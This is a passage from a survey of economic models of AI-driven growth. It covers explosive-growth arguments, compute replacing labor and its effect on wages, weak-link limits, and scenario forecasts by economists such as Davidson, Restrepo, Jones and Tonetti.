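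*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which growth can accelerate without any researchers. It assumes that machines improve by learning from data and that work produces data as a by-product. For example, a self-driving delivery van records its trips, and the records help the next version drive better. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation slows and people keep doing a shrinking share of tasks for a long time. If output can also buy more capital, growth explodes within a finite time, even when extra data helps less and less and equipment wears out quickly. This weakens the objection that AI will run out of data about real work, since the supply of data would grow with the economy.

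Each of these models assumes that machines can eventually do every task, or come close enough that people no longer limit output. The acceleration follows from that shared assumption, so the models do not provide fully independent evidence.

### The return of an older feedback

Kremer's history of population shows the same feedback with people in place of machines. In Davidson's account, this feedback ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth became roughly constant. Digital workers would restore the feedback, because a richer economy could again support more workers.

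Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains this in *The Duplicator* (2021) with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies people. He imagines 100 people who produce 100 units of goods a year. Each new copy takes 10 units to make, and the 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. Output would grow 5% a year from new ideas alone and 10% from copying alone. If both happen and ideas increase with the population, output grows 15.5% in the second year and about 33% in the tenth. The example leaves out the difficulty of finding ideas, so it shows the mechanism better than the likely speed.

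As in Hanson's scenario, exceptional people would no longer be scarce. Copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could follow up every experiment she now has no time for. Karnofsky thinks the economy might double every year or even every month.

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a sequel on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes copies that are software. One person could have hundreds of copies try different approaches to a problem and keep the copy that did best. Karnofsky expects their lack of bodies to matter little, because the feedback only requires them to produce more computers. They could do the design work themselves and direct robots in mines, chip factories and solar plants. The digital population's growth would therefore depend on robots that nobody has yet built in nearly the numbers needed.

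### How far history supports the forecast

No country has sustained growth anywhere near 30% a year. China averaged about 9.5% between 1979 and 2018 while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson answers that the lack of precedent doesn't rule out 30%, because growth has risen far above all previous rates before. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900.

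David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of accelerating growth to 12,000 years of estimates. The curve fits well overall, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. But growth was faster around the Industrial Revolution than the curve predicts, and much slower after 1960. The theory implies such a slowdown once population stops responding to income. The faster growth around the Industrial Revolution is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it suggests a single jump instead of a smooth acceleration. According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth also describes a single jump. If that research is right, there is no general law of acceleration that would make growth speed up again, although another jump could still occur.

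Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times, as it does in Jones's model. Populations are leveling off, so if that explanation is right, continued 2% growth is one of the less likely outcomes, even though it looks like the safe forecast.

The experts in the largest survey that Davidson found did not expect explosive growth. Each thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them growth data only from 1900 onward and did not mention AI, and few of them specialized in such long-term forecasts. We can therefore infer little from their answers about what they would expect if machines could do most human work.

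### Nine reasons it might not happen

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do nearly all human work:

| Objection | Part of their reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | England banned exports of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, and smugglers defeated the ban | 10–33% |
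| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Output could grow about 100-fold before land or energy ran out | 10–33% |
| Automation will take many decades | The last tasks to be automated raise output the most, so growth would come late but fast | 10–33% |
| Firms won't trust AI to do what they want | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | 10–33% |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in measuring output have been small | 10–33% |
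| Research will be harder than expected | Cheap digital workers could raise growth without new ideas | 1–10% |
| Customers will prefer human service | Output could still rise eightfold if people kept a quarter of tasks | 1–10% |
| Computers and electricity didn't speed up growth | Neither made labor accumulable | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit growth | The economy is still very far from those limits | 1–10% |

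Shortages of other inputs are probably the most serious of these. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth sped up about thirtyfold after the farming era before a new limit, the birth rate, stopped the acceleration. A crude extrapolation from that one case gives a 40% chance that another limit appears before the growth rate rises tenfold again. They lower this figure partly because there is so much unused land and energy. But output would increase 100-fold in less than 18 years at 30% a year, and in under seven months if it doubled monthly. Their reply supports the possibility of a period of explosive growth, but it gives much less support to the speeds Hanson and Karnofsky consider.

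Several of their replies rely on the claim that partial automation would be enough. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks and people do the rest. Everyone can then move into the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks has ten times as many workers. If σ is 0.5, the abundance of everything else raises output another tenfold, for a total of 100-fold. If that happened in less than 18 years, it would count as explosive growth even without any acceleration. But the calculation assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task, and the result depends heavily on σ. At a σ of one third, which is a serious possibility in weak-link models, the total is about 32-fold. If people also kept a quarter of the tasks instead of a tenth, it would be eightfold, which would have to happen within about eight years to qualify.

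Each of the nine objections is a modest risk on its own. If they were independent, and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33 to 66%, or about as likely as not, if AI that can do nearly all work arrives. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. AI capable enough to get around one shortage could probably get around others, and the resulting profits would weaken support for regulation. This is plausible, but their estimate depends on how strongly the objections are linked, which they do not measure.

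They warn against high confidence that explosive growth will or won't happen. Growth models have never had to describe an economy without a labor shortage, and institutions may explain more of past growth than the number of people having ideas. They also consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

### How the estimates have moved

Davidson was more cautious, and in 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He based this on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a more than one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since added a note to the report that some of its content may be outdated. In later work, Davidson, Korinek and others ask a narrower question, whether automating AI research alone could set off a growth explosion.

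Hanson has changed his forecast of both how fast output will grow and when the faster growth will begin. In 2001 he defended his model by citing his own extrapolation of world growth, whose median forecast was that output would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. By the time of *The Age of Em* he expected output to double every month, but only after emulations arrived, which he thought might take a century.

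In newer work, published with colleagues in 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu present a model with an earlier start. According to Trammell and Korinek, the model predicts that machines could do almost all research and development within several years, with rapid growth afterward. Trammell and Korinek describe parts of it as speculative.

When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025, economic statistics did not yet show rising growth or a steep climb in information technology's share of capital. In 2021 Davidson took similar evidence as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about 20 years. Trammell and Korinek draw a weaker conclusion, because the statistics would give little warning if AI first sped up research and only later took over production. The price of a digital worker and the growth of the stock of chips should change before output does.

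## Computing power as the new limit on labor

Copying a digital worker costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips. If AI could do all the work that people do, the supply of labor would depend on the stock of chips rather than on births. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what this would mean for growth and wages.

Restrepo assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to make computers do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. Work that can be automated may still not be worth automating. For example, a digital therapist might need so much compute that a human one remains cheaper. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy together with compute and assumes that computers have machines to control.

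### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or the value of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is work that can stay fixed in quantity, without becoming extremely expensive, while the rest of the economy grows. Crafts and hospitality may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests academic economics might be too.

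In his model, computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, and only supplementary work can remain exclusively human. This seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, by which people would keep the tasks they are relatively best at, but it follows because compute grows and the number of people doesn't. If people alone did some essential task, it would hold back everything else, and using compute for that task would soon be more valuable than any other use.

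In a hypothetical economy of 100 people that produces only deliveries, each delivery takes one unit of planning and one of driving, and a person can do one unit of either in a day. Without computers, 50 people plan and 50 drive, making 50 deliveries a day. If computers take over the planning, all 100 people can drive, but they can't make more than 100 deliveries a day, however many computers they have.

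Now suppose that computers can drive too, using 4 units of compute per delivery, while planning takes 1. People keep driving because that saves the most compute. Once there is enough compute for all the planning, the total is:

deliveries = (compute + 4 × people) / 5

Each extra unit of compute adds 0.2 deliveries. Each extra person adds 0.8 deliveries, the same as 4 units of compute, and in a competitive market the person's wage is also worth 0.8 deliveries.

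| Compute | Deliveries | Total wages, in deliveries | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 9,600 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

Restrepo proves that output becomes linear in this way whenever doubling all inputs doubles output. Before AGI, human labor limits how much additional compute can raise output. Afterward, output is the sum of what compute and people contribute, so it can grow as fast as compute even if the population shrinks. If half the people left the largest economy in the table, deliveries would fall by only 2%.

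When compute was plentiful but computers could only plan, the drivers could each earn a full delivery. Software that drives cuts this to 0.8 of a delivery. Restrepo expects sudden losses like this if the economy has plenty of chips and is waiting for better software. If chips are scarce instead, firms automate each task gradually, and wages change without jumps.

### The price of a year's work

In Restrepo's model, a person's wage settles at the value of the compute that would reproduce their work. If they can do several tasks, the one that would need the most compute sets the wage.

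A rough example uses prices from 2026. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips could match the processing power of about 100,000 human brains, or roughly five chips per brain. An index of actual transactions put the rent of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If software were as efficient as the brain, replacing a person for a 2,000-hour year would cost:

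5 chips × 2,000 hours × $2.74 = $27,400

An employer would not pay a person more than this for the same work. The limit moves with the rent and with the number of chips the work needs:

| Case | Highest yearly wage |
|---|---|
| Five chips at $2.74 an hour | $27,400 |
| The rent halves | $13,700 |
| Better software needs only one chip | $5,480 |
| Another use of the chips pays $10 an hour | $100,000 |

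In the last case, drug companies might be willing to pay $10 an hour for each chip. Replacing a clerk with five chips would then mean giving up $100,000 a year, so the clerk could earn up to that amount. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a robot that does someone's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, power companies will charge a lot for it.

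Chip rents have been rising. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% in October. But AI work can get cheaper even when chip rents rise. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of AI models, weighted by tokens, fell 39% in a month when chip rents rose. More efficient models, lower profit margins or customers switching to cheaper models could each explain the drop.

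Estimates based on the brain's computing power are a poor guide to the cost of work that AI models already do well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer would earn $50 to $100. At that rate, 2,000 hours of the model's work would cost $2,000 to $20,000. The cost of running AI does not limit wages for work that no model can yet do.

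### Would labor's share really fall to zero?

In the delivery economy, total wages stay the same while labor's share of income falls from 40% to 4%. Restrepo's general limit on labor's share depends on how much work the chips can do. Labor receives at most 9% of income if they can do ten times as much as all workers together, and at most 1% if they can do 100 times as much.

Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, doubts that AI will receive nearly all income. The number of computers has soared over the past 25 years, but their prices have fallen even faster, so the share of American output paid to computers has dropped from about 3% to 2%. AI's share could fall the same way, leaving more income for whatever stays scarce. In Restrepo's model this can't happen, because extra compute can always do more of every essential task, which keeps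 its price from falling toward zero. The computers in Jones's example could not replace the people who used them, so their history is better evidence about partial automation than about Restrepo's scenario.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption that computers can do everything. If output depends equally on mental and physical work, and computers can never do some essential physical task, labor keeps half of all income. If computers can do the task but need an enormous amount of compute, labor keeps this share only temporarily. In Bara's example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows about 22% a year. Computers can then take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, they could take over the physical work after 20 years. Bara's figures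 are rough, so the example mainly shows how much the timing depends on the growth of compute.

Workers can earn more than before even as their share of income shrinks. Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse off, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But this argument holds only if compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. Trammell describes two ways wages could fall. Robots might crowd people out of limited land and natural resources, or investors might stop buying the tools that make people productive. For example, a driver earns less if the money for her next truck goes into chips instead. Trammell takes no position on how likely this is.

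### Labor that someone can own

Several recent papers add AI to growth models as a separate input that is both labor and capital, which affects who pays for automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* notes that workers' savings fund part of it, so automating too fast could reduce the savings available for the next round. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and digital workers can fund all further automation. Automation can bring this point closer even if it lowers total output, because it shifts income toward the owners of those machines and digital workers. Adding digital workers always increases the owners' savings, but it raises human wages only if digital workers do not replace people too easily.

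In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models households that also choose how many children to have. In this model, better AI raises wages and slightly raises births, unless AI can replace labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on existing technology, while Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace anyone, so the two results probably apply to different stages of automation.

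### Putting compute into the growth formula

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the long-run growth formula, λn/(1 − φ), turns population growth of 1% a year into technology growth of 0.33%. Suppose that researchers are digital and compute grows 2.5 times a year. This is slightly faster than the stock of Nvidia chips, which Trammell and Korinek report has doubled about every ten months. As a continuous rate, 2.5 times a year is 92%, so:

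92% / 3 = about 31% a year

Technology would improve by 36% each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for 1 − φ, which give a similar rate of 29%.

This calculation holds only if digital workers do all the research, including any part that now depends on people running experiments, and if the ratio λ/(1 − φ) stays near one third with far more researchers than anyone has observed. Trammell and Korinek note that the data cannot show whether λ and 1 − φ are both high or both close to zero. If both are close to zero, extra researchers might raise growth only to a fixed ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also tests a formula in which growth rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under that formula, ten million times as many researchers would produce growth of about 20%, and compute growing 2.5-fold a year would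 take almost 18 years to supply them.

Growth could also be faster than 31%. The average ability of researchers may have fallen as more people became researchers, and developers could avoid this decline by copying only the best digital researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that estimates the ratio at three fifths after correcting for the decline. That ratio would raise growth to 55%.

Compute must also keep growing for several years. If technology starts out improving by 1% a year, the formula implies that its rate of improvement will reach half the long-run rate in about four years and 90% of it in about six. By then, compute will have grown roughly 250-fold.

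Paying for that much compute may be the hardest condition to meet. If output grows 31% a year and compute 92%, either a dollar must buy 46% more compute every year or compute must take a rising share of output. That share could rise, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American output, but even a tenfold rise would close the gap for less than four years. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on AI compute grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, so higher spending probably accounts for much of the recent growth in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend of hardware prices halving every two and a half years. At that rate, and with a constant share of output, compute would grow only 42% a year and technology 14%.

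These figures also assume that people still do the production work. In Restrepo's model, chips do both research and production:

growth rate of output = growth rate of compute × (1 + 1/(1 − φ))

With the same numbers, output grows at a continuous rate of 122%, so it more than triples every year. Wages rise 31% a year along with technology, so labor's share still shrinks. Output never becomes infinite, because its growth rate is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute.

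### When digital workers produce more compute

Restrepo takes the growth rate of compute as given. Economists who expect explosive growth reply that digital workers would also design chips and help build the factories that make them. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, and chips don't get more expensive, compute grows at least as fast as output. In Restrepo's formula, output in turn grows faster than compute. Together, these two conditions produce the same accelerating feedback as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

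The reply holds if digital workers can do most production and if more spending can expand the supply of chips, power and machines. If people must still do the production work, chips speed up only research, and growth settles at a steady rate such as the 14% above.

Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues built this feedback into a model called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the model can pass 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% when it has automated roughly 50 to 70%. After they added uncertain returns, obstacles to changing jobs and weaker incentives for research, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. However, the model implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the largest commitments they mention. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the difference. Investors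 may be too cautious, or the model may leave out whatever makes such rapid expansion unprofitable.

Better software could increase the number of digital workers without any new chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI labor as compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the software further. With a fixed stock of chips, this feedback becomes explosive if λ is greater than 1 − φ for software research.

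With the economy-wide ratio of one third, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. Doubling the chips eventually makes software 26% more efficient than it would otherwise have been. That allows 26% more researchers, who add another 8%, and the total approaches 41%. If the ratio is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that it is above 1 for software, because the compute needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of AI researchers. But this estimate does not account for other inputs to research. If better software also requires more computing for experiments, the stock of chips would still limit how fast software can improve.

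## Weak links and why abundant labor may add little

Restrepo's results hold only if computers can do every necessary kind of work. Many economists expect some of that work to need people for decades, which would limit total output.

Aghion and colleagues set out a standard version of this argument. They treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process in which machines have taken over one task after another for more than 200 years.

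Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Kremer, who also wrote the study of population and technology, named his model of weak links after the O-ring, a rubber seal. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because O-rings turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of a car with some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour. The car can still go only as fast as its weakest parts allow.

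### How much unlimited work would add

Suppose that some tasks now receive a share s of all spending. Digital workers make these tasks q times as abundant, and the amount of everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output as a multiple of today's is:

output = (s · q^(−(1−σ)/σ) + 1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on q is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as q grows. If q is unlimited, only the other work matters:

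highest possible output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula to test extreme cases. At σ = 0.5, it works like saving time on a commute. If an elevator ride takes 2 minutes of a 100-minute commute, an instant elevator still leaves 98 minutes, so you could make about 2% more trips in the same time. Similarly, software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Unlimited work on tasks worth half of output would double output, but only once.

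| Tasks that become unlimited, by share of spending | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of what labor earns) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The results depend heavily on σ, especially in the bottom row. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates also reflect firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment, and nobody has observed what happens when half of all work becomes almost free.

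The formula also leaves out what happens to the workers whose jobs are automated. Suppose that capital, cognitive work and other work each receive a third of income. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19% if the former cognitive workers do no other work, and by 48% if they all move into the other work and do it equally well. At σ = 0.5, the same move raises the gain from 50% to 100%. These are still one-time gains, and a 48% gain spread over 20 years would add about two percentage points a year to growth.

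Spending shifts toward whatever stays scarce. If tasks worth half of output become 100 times as abundant at σ = 0.5, their share of spending falls from 50% to 1%, because their price falls much faster than their use rises. Another 100-fold increase would add about 1% to output. The falling share of income paid to computers fits this pattern.

### Growth of 2% through 150 years of inventions

Average income in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet. The main example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) is the transistor. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because the computer calculates almost instantly but a person still has to decide what to calculate.

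The same reasoning applies within a single job. In a talk in May 2026, Jones recalled that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Wages fall when AI can do every task in a job, as Jones expects for Uber drivers.

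The steady 2% doesn't prove that AI can't raise growth. Jones points out that growth might have slowed without all those inventions, in which case AI could keep it at 2% for a while longer. He also thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. According to Conversable Economist's summary of his published essay, Jones estimates that replacing all cognitive labor would raise output by 19% if that labor made up half of all inputs. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2, a lower value than most estimates of σ.

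### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure what automation has done for American growth. They study total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. In private business it rose 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They divide it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

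The improvements are measured within a given task. For plowing, machines' improvement is how much better tractors have become, and people's is how much better people have become at plowing by hand. The baseline combines people's improvement with any general gains that help every task.

To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No official statistics record this, so they had ChatGPT list at least 100 necessary tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did moved to machines.

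When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this alone would raise labor's measured productivity by 1.7% / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. The actual rise was 2.3%, so the baseline is about −0.1%. People apparently got no better at the tasks they kept, apart from gains due to more schooling, which the statistics count separately. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people:

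−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2%

The lead was at least 9.5 points in the computer industry, where it was largest, and 3.2 points in agriculture, where it was smallest.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. In the computer industry, stopping automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of productivity growth.

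These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, machines' lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points or more and warned that the numbers would change.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as in production, and this raises output again. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, the values used earlier for the growth of ideas, and let the population grow by 1% a year. In one case machines improve as they have in American private business, and in the other they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. The March 2026 version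 gives these results:

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In Jones's slides from May, income in the slow case is 15% above trend, up from 13% in the March version, and growth in the fast case reaches 13%, up from nearly 10%. The fast case begins in 2020 with more than twice the actual US growth, so its dates are probably too early even if its mechanism is right.

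The slow case doesn't stay slow forever. Its long-run growth rate depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi):

long-run growth rate = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, and growth becomes explosive when Φ exceeds 1, much as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model when their feedback sum passes 1. In the fast case Φ is about 2. In the slow case it is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. That figure depends heavily on the exact value of Φ, since 0.90 would give 9%. Like those who expect explosive growth, Jones and Tonetti think automation can eventually produce it, and the two sides disagree mainly about when.

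Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slow case, these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so the forecast for this century depends on how quickly machines take over tasks and very little on whether some tasks will always require people.

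### What would have to happen for 10% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly and that standard growth theory allows such growth. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they do not call it a forecast.

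They suggest estimating how rich a country will be before estimating its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, more than twice the American average. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30. Someone who finds 15% growth plausible may not have pictured an economy that size.

Moll and Imas argue that five conditions must all hold for double-digit growth:

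- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition restates the weak-link argument in terms of spending. If people spend their savings from cheap software on nursing, land or live performances, economic growth will depend mostly on how quickly those improve. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's basic model can reach 30% growth without new technology.

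Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong about the next decade, because several years of 12% growth would refute their claim.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reach much faster growth in one scenario, although their model also has weak links. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones is thus a co-author of both this paper and the much slower simulations with Tonetti. The shares of tasks and two of the unemployment rates in this table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026):

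| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, output is growing 15% a year by 2030, and labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5% lower for cognitive workers and 34% higher in all other occupations, such as construction, because that work is now the scarce input.

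These results are compatible with the weak-link formula. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, so unlimited work on a third of the economy's tasks could raise output by 50% even if displaced workers did nothing else. The extreme scenario's 32% is well below that. Weak links limit how much a given amount of automation can add in total, but the economy could still get most of that gain within a few years if firms automate that quickly.

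The difference between 2.5% growth in 2075 and 15% in 2030 therefore comes mostly from the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti derive that pace from American history. Korinek and colleagues choose it for each scenario and give no probabilities. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI. Putting the median answers into the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario, which is the middle one. This shows that the public doesn't consider that scenario extreme, but few respondents could know how quickly firms will adopt AI.

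In every scenario, AI's contribution to research raises labor productivity by well under 1%. Research still needs physical work, which AI cannot do in the model, and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues consider these gains a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Their scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they don't model rapid progress in robotics.

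### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as an account of past automation. He mainly objects that data from the last 40 years or more can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last three to five. AI might make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier results, which would raise λ and φ, the exponents that Jones and Tonetti hold constant.

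He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines, that investment could increase. This alone would change little, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already fully replace people at any task the machines do cheaply enough, and investment already produces more machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they became good at the last tasks left to people sooner than machines in general do.

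Another of Coey's suggestions challenges the slow forecast more strongly. In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Real companies would direct their research at the weak links, because whoever automated one would earn the most. But past companies also responded to this incentive, so the historical rate of automation already includes some of its effect. Coey would need to show that AI makes such research much easier to redirect. He admits that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

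The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones most directly about dates, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will do for at least several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, because AI systems now transfer what they learn from one task to another, whereas earlier machines had to be good at one thing at a time. Most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, too early to show any effect of this change.

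The blogger argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. That is too strong, because the formula applies to any scarce input, and the blogger expects shortages of energy and other inputs to limit growth after 2030. But power plants, unlike people, can be built, so an energy shortage would slow growth only until enough of them were finished.

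### How quickly machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti's equations make it possible to estimate the pace of automation that each side needs. If capital's share of income stays steady and people improve by 0.5% a year at the tasks they keep, then:

growth of income per person ≈ 0.5% + (share of remaining human tasks automated each year) / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over 6–7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth of 30% requires about 20%. The rate in American private business since 1950 has been 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it has been only 4.2%. If capital's share rises, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario, automation has to be faster still. If machines took over 20% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share of tasks would fall from 19% to about 2% in ten years.

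People who expect explosive growth therefore have to show that automation across the whole economy, including physical work, can proceed at roughly ten times its historical rate. The Bayesian Investor post relies mainly on measurements by the AI evaluator METR of the increasingly long tasks AI can complete. These are good evidence that AI's abilities are improving quickly, but weaker evidence about how soon hospitals and builders will hand over their work. The post also extends the trend to physical tasks without testing whether it holds there. Its author expects Jones's model to produce 30% growth with faster automation, but has not run it.

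Economists who expect slow growth have to show that the remaining tasks are hard to automate and hard to avoid. A firm can sometimes redesign a product to eliminate a step that is hard to automate, as builders do when they assemble walls in a factory with the wiring already inside. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, but assume the task itself always remains necessary. Their conclusion also depends on the pace of automation staying near its historical average, although none of their data cover the years in which AI agents began to do whole jobs' worth of office work.

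## How many workers the world's chips can run

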